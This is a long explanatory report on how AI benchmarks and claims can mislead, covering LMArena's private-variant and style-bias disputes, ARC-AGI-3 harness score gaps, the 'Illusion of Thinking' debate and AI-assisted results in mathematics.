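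Many models have similar ratings, so a fall of 30 places may reflect only a small drop in rating. The released Maverick was reasonably good by other measures. Epoch AI's *Llama 4 Maverick* places it 15th of the 101 models Epoch tracked at the time, using an index that combines many benchmarks. But the rating of 1417 did not indicate how users would rate the released model.

LMArena was also partly to blame. It later said it had always published results only for publicly available models, and by that rule the experimental version should not have been on the leaderboard. Arena's current rules, in *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, are stricter. A developer that wants a rating listed before release must publicly commit to releasing the model within two weeks and confirm in writing that the tested version is identical to the one it will release. If the two differ, Arena removes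 the model until it can test the released one.

### Private variants and unequal access to data

Three weeks after the Llama 4 dispute, a group led by researchers at Cohere, which had entered several of its own language models on the site, published a broader criticism. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) combined records of about two million battles, covering 243 models from 42 developers.

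These records left out private tests, in which a developer enters an unreleased model under a code name. To find these tests, the researchers ran 5,864 battles between January and March 2025. They asked each model to identify itself and voted for a tie to avoid affecting the ratings. They attributed 27 private variants on the main leaderboard to Meta, 10 to Google and 7 to Amazon. Meta had another 16 on the leaderboard for images.

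The method is approximate because a model's answer about its origin can be wrong. Several of LMArena's own experimental systems, which pass each prompt on to another model, answered that they were ChatGPT. For some of Meta's variants, the attribution rests on only one or two answers. Still, LMArena did not dispute the count in its published response.

A developer that tests privately can choose which variant to publish and withhold the other scores. It also collects data, because any developer that runs its own model for the site sees every prompt the model receives. Other developers could request only 20% of the data involving their models. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of all the data and Google 19.2%, compared with 29.7% for 83 open-weight models combined.

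Some models also appeared far more often than others. On their busiest days, one OpenAI model and one Google model each took part in about 34% of the sampled battles, while the startup Reka's highest figure was 3.3%. The real difference was probably smaller, because the samples included only 100 to 200 battles a day and a company with many models has more chances of an unusually high daily figure.

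Prompts from the site are useful for training because some of them recur. About 7% of the prompts that Cohere's models received in December 2024 were repeated word for word in January. To estimate how much a developer could gain, the researchers trained three copies of a small Cohere model, varying only the share of training data from Arena battles. They tested the copies on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from the site, with GPT-4o as the judge and Llama 3.1 8B as the opponent.

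| Share of Arena data in training | Win rate on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The rise from 23.5% to 49.9% is the paper's "112%" gain. It corresponds to about 205 points under the rating formula, if people would vote as GPT-4o did. Singh and colleagues read the flat scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, as a sign of overfitting to the site. But the scores could also be flat because a model can become much better at conversation without learning new facts. Testing the three copies on conversations from a different group of users would have separated the two explanations better.

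### What choosing the best of 27 adds

Suppose that Meta's 27 variants were equally good, with a true rating of 1400, and that each measured rating had a random error with a standard deviation of 10 points. That size is realistic, since Singh and colleagues show that n votes between evenly matched models give an error of about 347/√n points, which is 10 points for 1,200 votes.

Some variants will be lucky and some unlucky. The highest of 27 values drawn from a bell curve is, on average, 2.0 standard deviations above the middle, so the best variant should score about

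1400 + 2.0 × 10 = 1420

The developer gains 20 points without improving anything, like the imaginary developer who tested 20 equal models on secret mathematics problems. The shortcut formula in the paper's appendix, σ√(2 ln N), gives 26 points because it calculates an upper limit, not the average.

A 20-point lead raises the expected win rate only from 50% to 53%, but it can move a model several places on a crowded leaderboard. When Cohere entered two identical copies of its Aya Vision 8B model, they scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. Luck of this size could not plausibly explain a difference of 30 places between the two Mavericks, so the experimental version really was better at winning votes.

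A fresh measurement removes the 20 points. The chosen variant came first partly because its early votes happened to favour it, and new voters have no reason to repeat that luck. Its new rating will be too high as often as too low, so on average it comes out at 1400. New votes do here what a held-out test does for a benchmark. But if the site mixes the old votes with the new ones, some of the bias remains. With 1,200 old votes and 2,000 new ones, it would be about

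20 × 1,200 / 3,200 = 7.5 points

Since September 2025, Arena has marked a privately tested model's score as preliminary until the model has received enough votes after its release, according to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*.

The calculation changes if the variants really differ. Suppose their true ratings have a standard deviation of 20 points and the measurement error is still 10. The measured ratings then have a standard deviation of √(20² + 10²), or about 22, and the best of 27 should score about 45 points above the average variant. About 36 of those points are real, and the other 9 are luck that fresh votes would remove.

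Most of the argument between Cohere and LMArena is about those 36 points. In *Feedback on Figure 7*, a response to the paper's simulation, LMArena says that helping developers find their best model is part of a benchmark's job. That is reasonable for someone choosing a chatbot, because the selected model does please voters more. But a company that enters one variant is competing against the best of another company's 27, so the ranking is a poor comparison of the two companies' skill at building models.

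### LMArena's reply

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* answers the paper claim by claim. Singh and colleagues have since revised the paper, which settled some points.

| Claim | LMArena's reply | Where it stands |
|---|---|---|
| Open-source models get 8.8% of the data | Open models account for 40.9%, counting open-weight ones such as Llama | Mostly settled: the revised paper gives 8.9% for fully open-source models and 29.7% for open-weight ones |
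| Private testing can add 100 points | The simulation used an arbitrary spread; luck adds about 11 points after 50 variants and 3,000 votes, then fades | Close agreement on luck; disagreement on whether real differences between variants are a problem |
| Identical models got different ratings | The margins of error overlap | Both are right: the difference is noise, and a developer could still publish the higher score |
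| Large companies get preferential treatment | Anyone may test as many variants as the system can handle; Cohere tested nine in early 2025 | Disputed |
| The policy on private testing was unstated | It had been public since March 2024 | Partly settled: private testing was public, but the right to test several variants was not explicit |
| Arena data can improve performance by 112% | The test used ArenaHard and an AI judge, not Arena and its voters | Disputed |

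A year before the paper appeared, Willison (2024) quoted the policy's rule that developers could test unreleased models anonymously. In its reply, LMArena promised to state explicitly that developers could test several variants, and the current policy does so.

The same rules may still have affected developers differently. Singh and colleagues found no private tests by academic laboratories and suspect that only some developers knew how much testing the site would allow. LMArena says large companies submit more models because they develop more. Both explanations could be true, and the number of tests alone can't show whether LMArena ever turned a smaller developer away.

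The 112% figure is harder to settle. ArenaHard's rankings agree closely with those of the site's voters, which supports using it as a substitute. But that agreement comes from comparing ordinary models and might not hold for models trained on prompts like those in the test. The version of *The Leaderboard Illusion* presented at the NeurIPS conference keeps the figure and describes it as a gain on ArenaHard.

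LMArena also accepted some criticism. The paper had found that 205 of the 243 models had almost stopped appearing in battles, though LMArena had officially retired only 47. Removing models can distort ratings because the mix of prompts changes over time. The share in Russian rose from 1% in April 2023 to 15.7% in December 2024. A model that was good at Russian but retired before the rise would keep a rating in which Russian counted for little. LMArena has published a list of retired models since June 2025. It has not adopted the paper's main recommendations, to publish every private score and to limit each developer to perhaps three variants at a time.

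### Length, formatting and flattery

The site's operators had known since 2024 that voters reward presentation. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, added four features of each answer to the rating calculation: its length and its numbers of headings, lists and bold phrases. Length had by far the largest effect. They measured it as a relative difference:

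z = (length of A − length of B) / (length of A + length of B)

Adding twenty words therefore changes z much more for a short answer than for a long one. The calculation estimates the models' ratings and the number of rating points a given z adds at the same time. Suppose, for example, that z = 1 adds 100 points. A model whose answers are always three times as long as its opponents' has a z of 0.5, so 50 points of its ordinary rating come from length, and the corrected rating leaves them out.

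With this correction, GPT-4o mini and Grok-2 mini dropped below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose. The Decoder reported that the experimental Maverick fell only from second to fifth place, with a corrected rating of 1307. Length and formatting therefore don't seem to explain most of its lead over the released version.

Tone may explain more. In 2025, Arena extended the correction to emojis and to how positive an answer sounded, as judged by a Gemini model. This lowered the experimental Maverick and Grok-3 in the ranking and raised the more restrained Claude 3.7. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time, equivalent to a 100-point rating lead. The "very positive" category covers enthusiasm and encouragement in general, so this result is only indirect evidence about flattery. Voters also liked some very negative answers, probably because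 those voters had asked the model to make fun of them.

None of these corrections can fully separate style from quality. A step-by-step explanation makes an answer both longer and better, so the correction may take away points the model deserved. Li and colleagues acknowledge this and propose randomised experiments. Researchers could, for example, show voters the same answer with and without its emojis.

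Developers may need little data to exploit such preferences. *From Lists to Emojis* found that biased examples making up less than 1% of the training data were enough to create a strong preference for certain formats. Votes can also depend on things outside the answer. Scale AI's competing leaderboard, described in its *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025), corrects for loading time as well as length and formatting. In May 2026, Arena began counting votes from battles that interrupt an ordinary chat, and found that these voters favoured the answer on the left. They also favoured models from the company whose model had written the earlier replies. Arena now corrects for both biases.

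### Whether voters notice mistakes

People often ask a chatbot a question because they don't know the answer, so they find it hard to judge whether the reply is correct. *Style Over Substance* (2025) found that evaluators rated answers with factual errors more favourably than answers that were too short or had grammatical mistakes. In the same study, rating accuracy separately from other qualities made AI judges significantly better, especially on factual accuracy, but did not significantly improve crowd workers' ratings. One explanation is that the workers had missed the errors, which a separate accuracy rating would not fix.

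In an invented example, model A answers 90% of questions correctly and model B 70%, independently of each other, and they write equally well. A alone is right on 27% of questions and B alone on 7%. If voters always recognise the correct answer when only one is right, and otherwise choose at random, A wins 60% of the votes, a lead of 70 rating points. If they recognise it only a quarter of the time, A wins 52.5%, a lead of 17 points. An enthusiastic tone worth around 100 points to B would then easily put it ahead, despite its making three times as many mistakes.

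Voters' standards also change. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* studied the site's votes because visitors judge many of the same fixed models over many months without knowing their names. It found that standards had risen. But stricter voters aren't necessarily better at spotting errors, and a rating can't show whether they are, because it only compares models with each other.

Arena has tried to collect more informative judgements. In November 2025 it introduced a separate leaderboard for expert-level prompts, which make up 5.5% of the total. Someone who can write such a prompt may also be better at checking the answer. Since June 2026 it has also ranked agents by what happens during real work, such as whether users download the files, complain or try again. These signals can mislead too. Until October, one score measured how quickly an agent recovered after a failed command,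 so an agent whose commands never failed got no credit.

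## ARC-AGI-3 scores under two test set-ups

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of small computer games whose rules the player has to discover. Software counts the moves, so an enthusiastic tone can't raise the score as it can when people vote in Chatbot Arena. Even so, in September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another on the same games. In November its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 70.3% and 100%.

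### Games without instructions

In the first two ARC-AGI benchmarks, a system sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns one grid into the other, and applies it to a new grid. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) instead presents games, each played on a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, the player can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nobody tells the player what the controls do or how to win. A game has at least six levels, and the later ones combine what the player learned in the earlier ones. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols, so general knowledge should help very little.

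To check that games couldn't be won by luck, the foundation ran programs that pressed controls at random for up to a million steps. It accepted a game only if these programs never completed any level beyond the easy first one. Like the do-nothing agent on τ-bench, this test measures what a system without the ability would score. The foundation also checked whether a single program could solve two games and be at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions combined. If so, the games were probably too similar.

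The score depends on how many actions a system needs to complete each level. Only moves in the game count as actions, so a model can reason for any length of time between them. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, about 500 members of the public played the games, and the baseline for each level is the median number of actions among the people who completed it. A system that takes more actions than the baseline gets less credit, which penalises trying every option. A model can therefore finish every level and still score well below 100%.

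ARC Prize says that humans can solve 100% of the games, but OpenAI estimates that the average tester would have scored about 48% on the public ones. By that estimate, a score of 100% is well above typical human performance.

### Which games developers can see

Anyone can play the 25 public games. ARC Prize uses a second, "semi-private" set for its main leaderboard. As with FrontierMath, the developers' computers receive these games during testing. ARC Prize requires the developers not to keep the data but acknowledges that some may leak over time. It uses a third, fully private set for its annual competition, in which the entries run without internet access.

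Keeping test tasks secret doesn't prevent every shortcut. If they closely resemble the public tasks, a developer can have a model generate millions of similar ones, solve them and train on the solutions, which prepares it for the secret tasks without any leak. The foundation believes this happened with the first two ARC-AGI benchmarks, whether or not the developers intended it. Its evidence is that Google's Gemini 3, given only grids of numbers, called 3 green and 6 magenta in its reasoning. Those are the colours ARC-AGI uses, but the prompt mentioned neither the colours nor the benchmark. This shows that the model had learned the format well, but not how much that raised its score.

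To detect overfitting, ARC Prize compares a model's scores on the public and semi-private games. It expects lower scores on the public games because they are harder. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol instead scored higher on them, with 13.3% compared with 7.8% on the semi-private games. The model may have seen material about the public games in training. However, scores this low depend on a few levels, and the difference is within the 15 points that ARC Prize tolerates for submissions.

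### The paired scores

The *standard harness* gives every model the same simple interface and lets it carry forward notes it selects. The *Provider Adapter* uses memory features the model's developer designed. For Astra, it preserves the model's private reasoning from one request to the next, in a form outsiders can't read. It also uses *compaction*, which replaces the older part of a long conversation with a summary.

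| Model | Games | Standard harness | Developer's memory features |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Public | 13.3% | 38.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Semi-private | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Semi-private | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Semi-private | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Semi-private | 81.2% | 97.7% |

OpenAI ran the GPT-5.6 Sol tests itself. ARC Prize ran both tests of GPT-6 Astra, so the 99.9% is not just the developer's own figure. The pairs of scores for GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon come from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, as does the lower score for Fable 5.2. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (November 2026) gives that lower score as 79%. Fable's higher score is on ARC Prize's *Results* page, which doesn't name the harness, though it is presumably the adapter.

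That page can mislead because it lists scores from both harnesses in one column. It shows GPT-5.6 at 7.78% in July and GPT-6 at 99.95% in September, an apparent gain of 92 points in two months. With the standard harness for both models, the gain was 55 points. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* criticised OpenAI for using the higher figure to announce an era of artificial general intelligence (AGI). ARC Prize calls Astra's results a major milestone but does not claim that Astra is AGI.

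The two headline scores also come from different levels of reasoning effort. Astra scored 62.7% without the adapter at maximum effort and 99.9% with it at a lower level. With the adapter at maximum effort, it scored 98.6%, so the harness made a difference of about 36 points. ARC Prize ran each setting once, but luck can't explain a gap that appeared at all six effort levels.

### The case for the developer's memory features

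After GPT-5.6 Sol scored badly, OpenAI examined the model's attempts. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move. The model could still see its past moves and brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again each time. The harness also deleted the oldest part of the record once it exceeded 175,000 characters. When OpenAI turned on retained reasoning and compaction, as it does in its own products, the score almost tripled and the model wrote about a sixth as much text.

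The argument that the standard harness hides ability is strong. People who play the games remember what they were thinking one move earlier, so a model that can't is at a disadvantage compared with them. Customers also use these models with the memory features on. The features contain no information about any game, so a model still has to find out what the controls do.

The efficiency figures support this view. With the adapter at maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many per level on average. The adapter run cost $17,332, compared with $26,098 for the standard run. If the adapter had merely allowed more trial and error, the number of actions should have gone up.

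Astra's scores at different levels of reasoning effort complicate OpenAI's explanation. They ranged from 17.5% to 62.7% with the standard harness and from 96.7% to 99.9% with the adapter. With reasoning effort set to "none", the adapter raised the score from 35.2% to 96.7%. If Astra did no private reasoning at that setting, there was none to preserve, so the gain must have come from another aspect of memory, which is how the adapter handles a long conversation.

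### The case for the standard harness

The choice of harness changes which model ranks higher. Fable 5.2 is about ten points ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra on the standard harness but two points behind it with the developers' features. A leaderboard is meant to compare models, but if each company supplies its own software, a higher score may reflect better software. The Decoder reports that ARC Prize defended its standardised approach on these grounds when OpenAI published its July results.

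Deciding what to remember may also be part of the ability the benchmark tests. With the standard harness, a model that discovers that a key rotates an object must recognise that this will matter later and write it down. The adapter keeps much more by default, so a model can succeed even if it is worse at judging what is important. ARC Prize expects a future AGI to manage without this help.

A harness can supply the solution. In tests with Duke University, a hand-crafted harness helped Claude Opus 4.6 score 97.1% on a game that the harness's designers knew, but the model scored 0% on an unfamiliar one, according to The Decoder. The designers had put their own understanding of the first game into the software. According to Noqta, a secondary source, François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI benchmarks, would prohibit harnesses built for the benchmark but allow general settings that every customer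 can use.

A test set-up can include a lot of engineering that goes beyond a general setting but stops short of a built-in solution. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a competition entry that scored 75.56% on the public leaderboard, using a compressed open-source model on a single graphics processor. The agents tested theories about each game in short bursts of moves and saved confirmed rules, rejected theories and reusable programs in files. Frieder didn't train the model on the test games, and credits the result to many design and training choices together. The score is higher than GPT-6.2 Astra's 70.3% on the standard harness, but few people would conclude that the compressed model is more capable. The two scores also aren't directly comparable, because the competition uses a different set of games.

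### Experiments that would separate the two readings

If the adapter supplied the solutions, a weaker model should also do very well with it. The closest test is OpenAI's run of GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored 38.3% with similar features. That run used the harder public games, so the comparison with Astra is rough, but it shows that the features alone don't solve the benchmark. Gemini's score of 97.5% also shows that the effect isn't limited to OpenAI's software. A better test would run old and new models on the same semi-private games, with each memory feature turned on separately. OpenAI published only the combined effect of its two settings.

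Another useful experiment would give every model the same good memory. Faisal reports that Alexis Fox and co-authors won ARC Prize's paper award for a method that keeps a complete history of the game and lets the model search it with code. If all the leading models scored near 100% with one such harness, poor memory would explain most of their low standard scores. Large remaining gaps would be evidence that the models themselves differ. But some models may have been trained to rely on their own developer's features, so even a shared harness can favour one of them.

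ARC Prize also tested Astra with PRO-LONG, a harness that let it write and run programs. In a maze game, Astra built a route finder, then added programs for combat and for predicting patrol movements. The human testers had no such tools, and ARC Prize treats these results as the joint performance of the model and its tools.

A test on new kinds of tasks, with the harness fixed in advance, would show how far the ability extends. Astra has already passed part of this test, because the semi-private games were supposed to be new to it, whereas Opus 4.6 failed as soon as the game changed. But all the games share a format and have fixed rules and a definite goal. A fair next test would use games with random events or several competing goals. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, the critic Marcus (2026) called the system impressive and said the key question was how robustly it can model unfamiliar worlds.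 ARC Prize plans a fourth benchmark for early 2027, but it will test invention, so a low score on it wouldn't show that the adapter had inflated the scores on the third.

For now, the adapter score is better evidence of what Astra can do in games of this type. The standard score measures how well it does with a poor memory. This handicap is nominally the same for every model, but it lowered Gemini 4 Argon's score by 48 points and Fable 5.2's by about 17. ARC Prize now reports both scores, and anyone who quotes one should say which harness produced it.

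### Apple's "The Illusion of Thinking"

ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reported scores of 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7, before OpenAI changed the settings. Scores this close to zero can mean that a model cannot learn a new game, but they can also come from a test that prevents it from succeeding.

An earlier dispute was about this point. In June 2025, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking*, which tested reasoning models on four kinds of puzzle of increasing size. These models write out a long chain of thought before they answer. Beyond a certain puzzle size, their accuracy fell to zero. Many readers took this as proof that the models did not really reason.

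In one of the puzzles, pairs of people have to cross a river in a small boat, and nobody may be with another person's partner unless their own partner is there too. With a boat for three, the puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs. The study included such cases and counted every answer to them as a failure. Running a correct solver first, a control that OSWorld also lacked, would have revealed the mistake.

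The Tower of Hanoi has a different problem. The player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, and may never put a larger disc on a smaller one. To move n discs, you move the top n − 1 out of the way, move the largest, and then move the others back on top of it. The number of moves is therefore

M(n) = 2M(n − 1) + 1 = 2ⁿ − 1

The puzzle takes 255 moves with eight discs and 32,767 with 15, and the models had to list every move. At about ten tokens (short chunks of text) per move, the solution for 15 discs needs roughly 330,000 tokens, but the researchers had set a limit of 64,000. On this estimate, the models could not list a full solution for more than 12 discs, even if they used no tokens for reasoning.

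*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025) raised both objections. It also reported that models could write a short program that printed the solution for 15 discs. Lawsen later said that the reply began as a joke and contained errors, but the point about the impossible crossings is correct. The program is weaker evidence because it shows that a model knows the method, which is in many textbooks, but not that it can carry out hundreds of steps without a mistake.

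In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Varela and colleagues (2025) repeated two of the original experiments. When given only solvable river crossings, the models solved some with more than 100 pairs. The number of moves is evidently a poor measure of difficulty, since a long solution can repeat one simple pattern many times. But the models still had trouble with the Tower of Hanoi at around eight discs, even when the researchers asked for only a few moves at a time.

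Some of Apple's findings therefore still hold. An eight-disc solution takes about 2,600 tokens, so the output limit can't explain failures there. The models of 2025 did make mistakes in long procedures, and telling them the correct procedure hardly helped. On small puzzles, ordinary models did as well as reasoning models or better, with less text. The models also wrote less reasoning as the puzzles approached the point of collapse, though they may have been giving up on an answer they expected to be too long.

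The drop in scores doesn't show that the models weren't reasoning. If a model gets each move right 99.9% of the time, it will complete eight discs without an error in 77% of attempts, ten discs in 36%, and 15 discs almost never. Its score falls from high to practically zero even though it is equally reliable on each move at every size. A person working without paper would show a similar drop, probably with fewer discs.

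### Retesting old claims of inability

Even a sound finding about what models can't do may soon be out of date. In November 2026, Queen and Zou reported a retest of 50 published findings on 20 models. They found that 22 (44%) had expired and 17 (34%) had weakened, which left 11 that still held in full. If the 50 were a random sample of such research, the true share of expired findings would probably be between 31% and 58%.

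When a finding that models can't do something no longer holds, the models may have improved, or the original test may have hidden an ability that the old models already had. Testing new models can't distinguish these explanations, so researchers have to give the *old* model a better test. ARC-AGI-3 has an example of each. Turning on the memory features revealed ability that GPT-5.6 Sol already had. On the standard harness, the rise from 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 62.7% for GPT-6 Astra came mainly from a better model.

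When a model solves a puzzle that earlier models failed, that does not prove it has the general ability. A famous failure attracts attention, and developers may train on the puzzle that caused it. The new success needs the same checks as any other high score, such as a test on a held-out version of the puzzle.

A claim of inability is therefore much stronger if it specifies the model, date, harness and compute limit, and if someone has confirmed that the task can be done within those limits. "Claude 3.7 Sonnet made errors on the eight-disc Tower of Hanoi" can stay true indefinitely, but a general claim such as "Language models can't carry out long procedures" needs a fresh test before anyone repeats it. For example, before launching ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, ARC Prize expected that action efficiency "would remain a dividing line between humans and AI", but by September Astra needed fewer moves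 than the median person on nearly every level.

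## Discoveries credited to AI in mathematics and biology

In October 2025, Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice-president of science, announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten "previously unsolved Erdős problems" and made progress on 11 others. Erdős left hundreds of open problems when he died in 1996. eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype* reports that Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that tracks them, called Weil's post "a dramatic misrepresentation". GPT-5 had found published papers that already solved the problems, and Weil deleted the post.

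Mark Sellke, a mathematician at OpenAI who had helped run the searches, had been more careful and written that the ten problems were "listed as open". As The Decoder explained, "open" on Bloom's site means only that Bloom doesn't know of a solution. Weil presented the problems as ones nobody had solved, and other OpenAI researchers repeated his claim.

With any claimed discovery, a reviewer has to ask whether the result is true, whether it is new, and whether the AI produced it. GPT-5's ten solutions were true, but the model had found them in existing work rather than worked them out. This was still useful, because finding an existing solution can save a researcher months of work on a problem that is already solved. On a benchmark such as SWE-bench Verified, looking up the solution would be contamination. Over the following months, AI tools helped reclassify about 100 Erdős problems as solved,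 mostly by finding overlooked papers. In many other cases, the models combined known theorems into a proof.

A hypothetical example shows why old solutions dominated at first. Suppose a site lists 650 problems as open, but 50 of them have a solution in some forgotten paper. A model finds half of those papers and solves 1% of the 600 problems that are really open. It then has 25 old solutions and 6 new ones, so 81% of its successes are old, although only 8% of the problems had an old solution. If a better model found the same 25 old solutions but solved 20% of the open problems, it would have 120 new solutions, and only 17% of its successes would be old. By August 2026, AI was solving several Erdős problems a month, according to Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design*. A new announcement is therefore more likely to be a real discovery than it was in 2025, but someone still has to search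 the literature each time.

### A proof that people read and a counterexample that anyone can check

In May 2026, an internal OpenAI model disproved one of Erdős's best-known conjectures. It concerns how to place n points on a flat surface so that as many pairs as possible are exactly one unit apart. A row of points spaced one unit apart gives n − 1 such pairs. A large square grid with the same spacing gives almost 2n, because most points have four neighbours at distance one and each pair involves two points. Reducing the grid spacing to one-fifth of a unit gives almost 6n, because a point three steps across and four steps up is then also exactly one unit away, so most points have 12 such neighbours.

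Erdős knew that well-chosen grids could do slightly better. In 1946 he conjectured that no arrangement could do much better. For any positive number ε, however small, the number of pairs should stay below n^(1+ε) once n is large enough. OpenAI's model disproved this by showing that, for some fixed ε, arrangements with arbitrarily many points exceed the limit.

No single drawing could prove this, because the claim concerns arbitrarily large numbers of points, so someone had to check the argument. Nine outside mathematicians verified it, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning...* (May 2026). Novelty was easier to establish here than for the ten problems of October 2025, because mathematicians had worked on the conjecture for 80 years and would very likely have noticed an earlier disproof.

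The counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture is much easier to check. The conjecture, which dates from 1939, is about maps that turn one point into another using polynomials, which are formulas built from addition and multiplication. An example with two variables is

F(x, y) = (x + y², y)

To test such a map, you calculate how fast each output changes with each input and arrange the results in a table, the Jacobian matrix. Its determinant measures how much the map stretches or shrinks a small region around a point. For F, the first output changes at rate 1 with x and 2y with y, and the second at rates 0 and 1. The determinant is therefore

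1 × 1 − 2y × 0 = 1

The variables cancel, so the determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere. F also has a polynomial inverse, which sends (u, v) to (u − v², v). The conjecture was that every polynomial map whose determinant is a nonzero constant has a polynomial inverse.

A map with an inverse can't send two different points to the same place, because the inverse could return only one of them. A polynomial map therefore refutes the conjecture if its determinant is a nonzero constant and it sends two different points to the same place. The map G(x, y) = (x², y) sends (1, 0) and (−1, 0) to the same point, but it isn't a counterexample because its determinant, 2x, isn't constant.

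By July 2026, a counterexample found with Anthropic's model Fable had shown that the Jacobian conjecture is false in three or more dimensions. To check the counterexample in three variables, a reviewer calculates nine rates of change, combines them into a determinant and confirms that every term containing a variable cancels. The reviewer then puts the counterexample's two points into the map and confirms that they give the same result. Ordinary algebra software can do these checks. The three-dimensional counterexample also gives one in every higher dimension, since you can add variables that the map leaves unchanged. It does not settle the case of two variables.

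In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (July 2026), the mathematician Terence Tao noted that the counterexample is extremely quick to verify and highly unlikely to be found by brute force. The second point is some evidence that the search used more than blind trial and error, which would probably have failed. But the determinant is the same whoever thought of the map, so checking it can't show how much the people using Fable contributed. A reviewer needs the prompts and transcripts to judge that.

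### What a proof checker guarantees

On 23 November 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture from the late 1970s about how hard certain formulas are to calculate, as Scott Aaronson describes in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (November 2026). The standard example compares two quantities calculated from a square table of numbers. For a table with a and b in the first row and c and d in the second, they are

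determinant = ad − bc
permanent = ad + bc

Written out in full, the determinant and the permanent of a table with 30 rows each have about 2.7 × 10³² products. The minus signs in the determinant allow a shortcut that needs only about 9,000 multiplications. The new proofs show that the permanent has no comparable shortcut. No method that uses only additions and multiplications can keep the number of steps below a fixed power of the number of rows.

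Both companies also published versions in Lean, a language in which every step of a proof is written as computer code. A small core program checks that each step follows from the axioms, the definitions and the earlier steps. If it accepts the whole proof, the theorem follows from those axioms and definitions unless the program has a bug, so a reviewer doesn't have to trust the AI or understand its argument. To guard against a bug, the reviewer can run the proof through a second, separately written checker.

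The reviewer also has to check that the proof is complete. In Lean, an author can write "sorry" to have a step accepted without proof, or add an axiom that assumes the difficult part. Lean can list everything a theorem depends on, so a reviewer who checks that list can easily find either one.

Translating the theorem into Lean is a more subtle source of error. Lean checks the proof of the formal statement, but only a person can decide whether that statement means the same as the headline. Even basic symbols can mislead. In Lean's natural numbers, 2 − 3 equals 0 because there are no negative numbers. For VP ≠ VNP, the definition of a permitted calculation is crucial. Mathematicians have known since 1982 that the permanent has no shortcut if subtraction and negative numbers are forbidden. If the formal definition had accidentally ruled them out, Lean would have accepted a proof of that much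 easier theorem. Reviewers can compare the formal definitions from two competing companies, so such a slip is less likely to go unnoticed.

With this division of labour, reviewers have to read only the statement and the definitions behind it, even if the proof runs to many thousands of lines. The statement and definitions are short for the Jacobian conjecture, but in other fields, writing the right definitions can be a research project.

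A headline can also go beyond what a Lean-checked theorem proves. In September 2026, about 10,000 OpenAI agents worked for 88 hours on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. They proved that a fluid that starts out smooth can, under a smooth external force, reach a point where the equations no longer have a smooth solution. TVP World's *OpenAI claims AI solved a Millennium Prize math problem* mentions the external force. This condition matters because the theorem doesn't cover a fluid with no external force, although the official prize problem allows such a force.

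The New York Times' *OpenAI says it solved Navier-Stokes Millennium Problem in 88 hours* went further and suggested that, at least in theory, the laws of physics would break down. But the equations treat water as continuous, while real water consists of molecules, so the equations would stop describing a real fluid accurately before it reached the breakdown. This doesn't make the proof less valid, because the theorem is about the equations.

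### The committee on quantum Yang–Mills theory

On 26 October 2026, OpenAI released a computer-checked proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory is mathematically well defined in four dimensions, three of space and one of time. In its pure form, the theory describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force without the quarks they act on. Physicists had used it for decades without such a proof, and definitions were an especially large part of the problem.

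*Quantum Yang–Mills Theory*, by Jaffe and Witten, sets out the official prize problem, which is to prove that the theory exists and that it has a mass gap, meaning that its lightest particle has a mass above zero. OpenAI's proof settles existence. The mass gap was still open in late November, according to Dan Kagan-Kans in *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution* (November 2026), so a headline saying that the whole prize problem was solved would be wrong.

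To prove that such a theory exists, you first need a list of axioms, the properties that any quantum field theory should have. In *Formalization of QFT*, Douglas, Hoback and colleagues (2026) used Lean to prove that one theory in four dimensions satisfies a standard list. This was the free theory, in which particles pass through one another without interacting, and mathematicians had long known the result. A formal statement that required only "a theory that satisfies the axioms" would therefore be true because of the free theory, and proving it would reveal nothing about the strong force. The statement also has to specify Yang–Mills theory, and people who know the physics have to judge whether it does.

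A committee of five outside experts examined OpenAI's proof and accepted it in November. In its report, *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, November 2026), the committee also criticises OpenAI for not properly crediting the earlier human work that the proof relies on.

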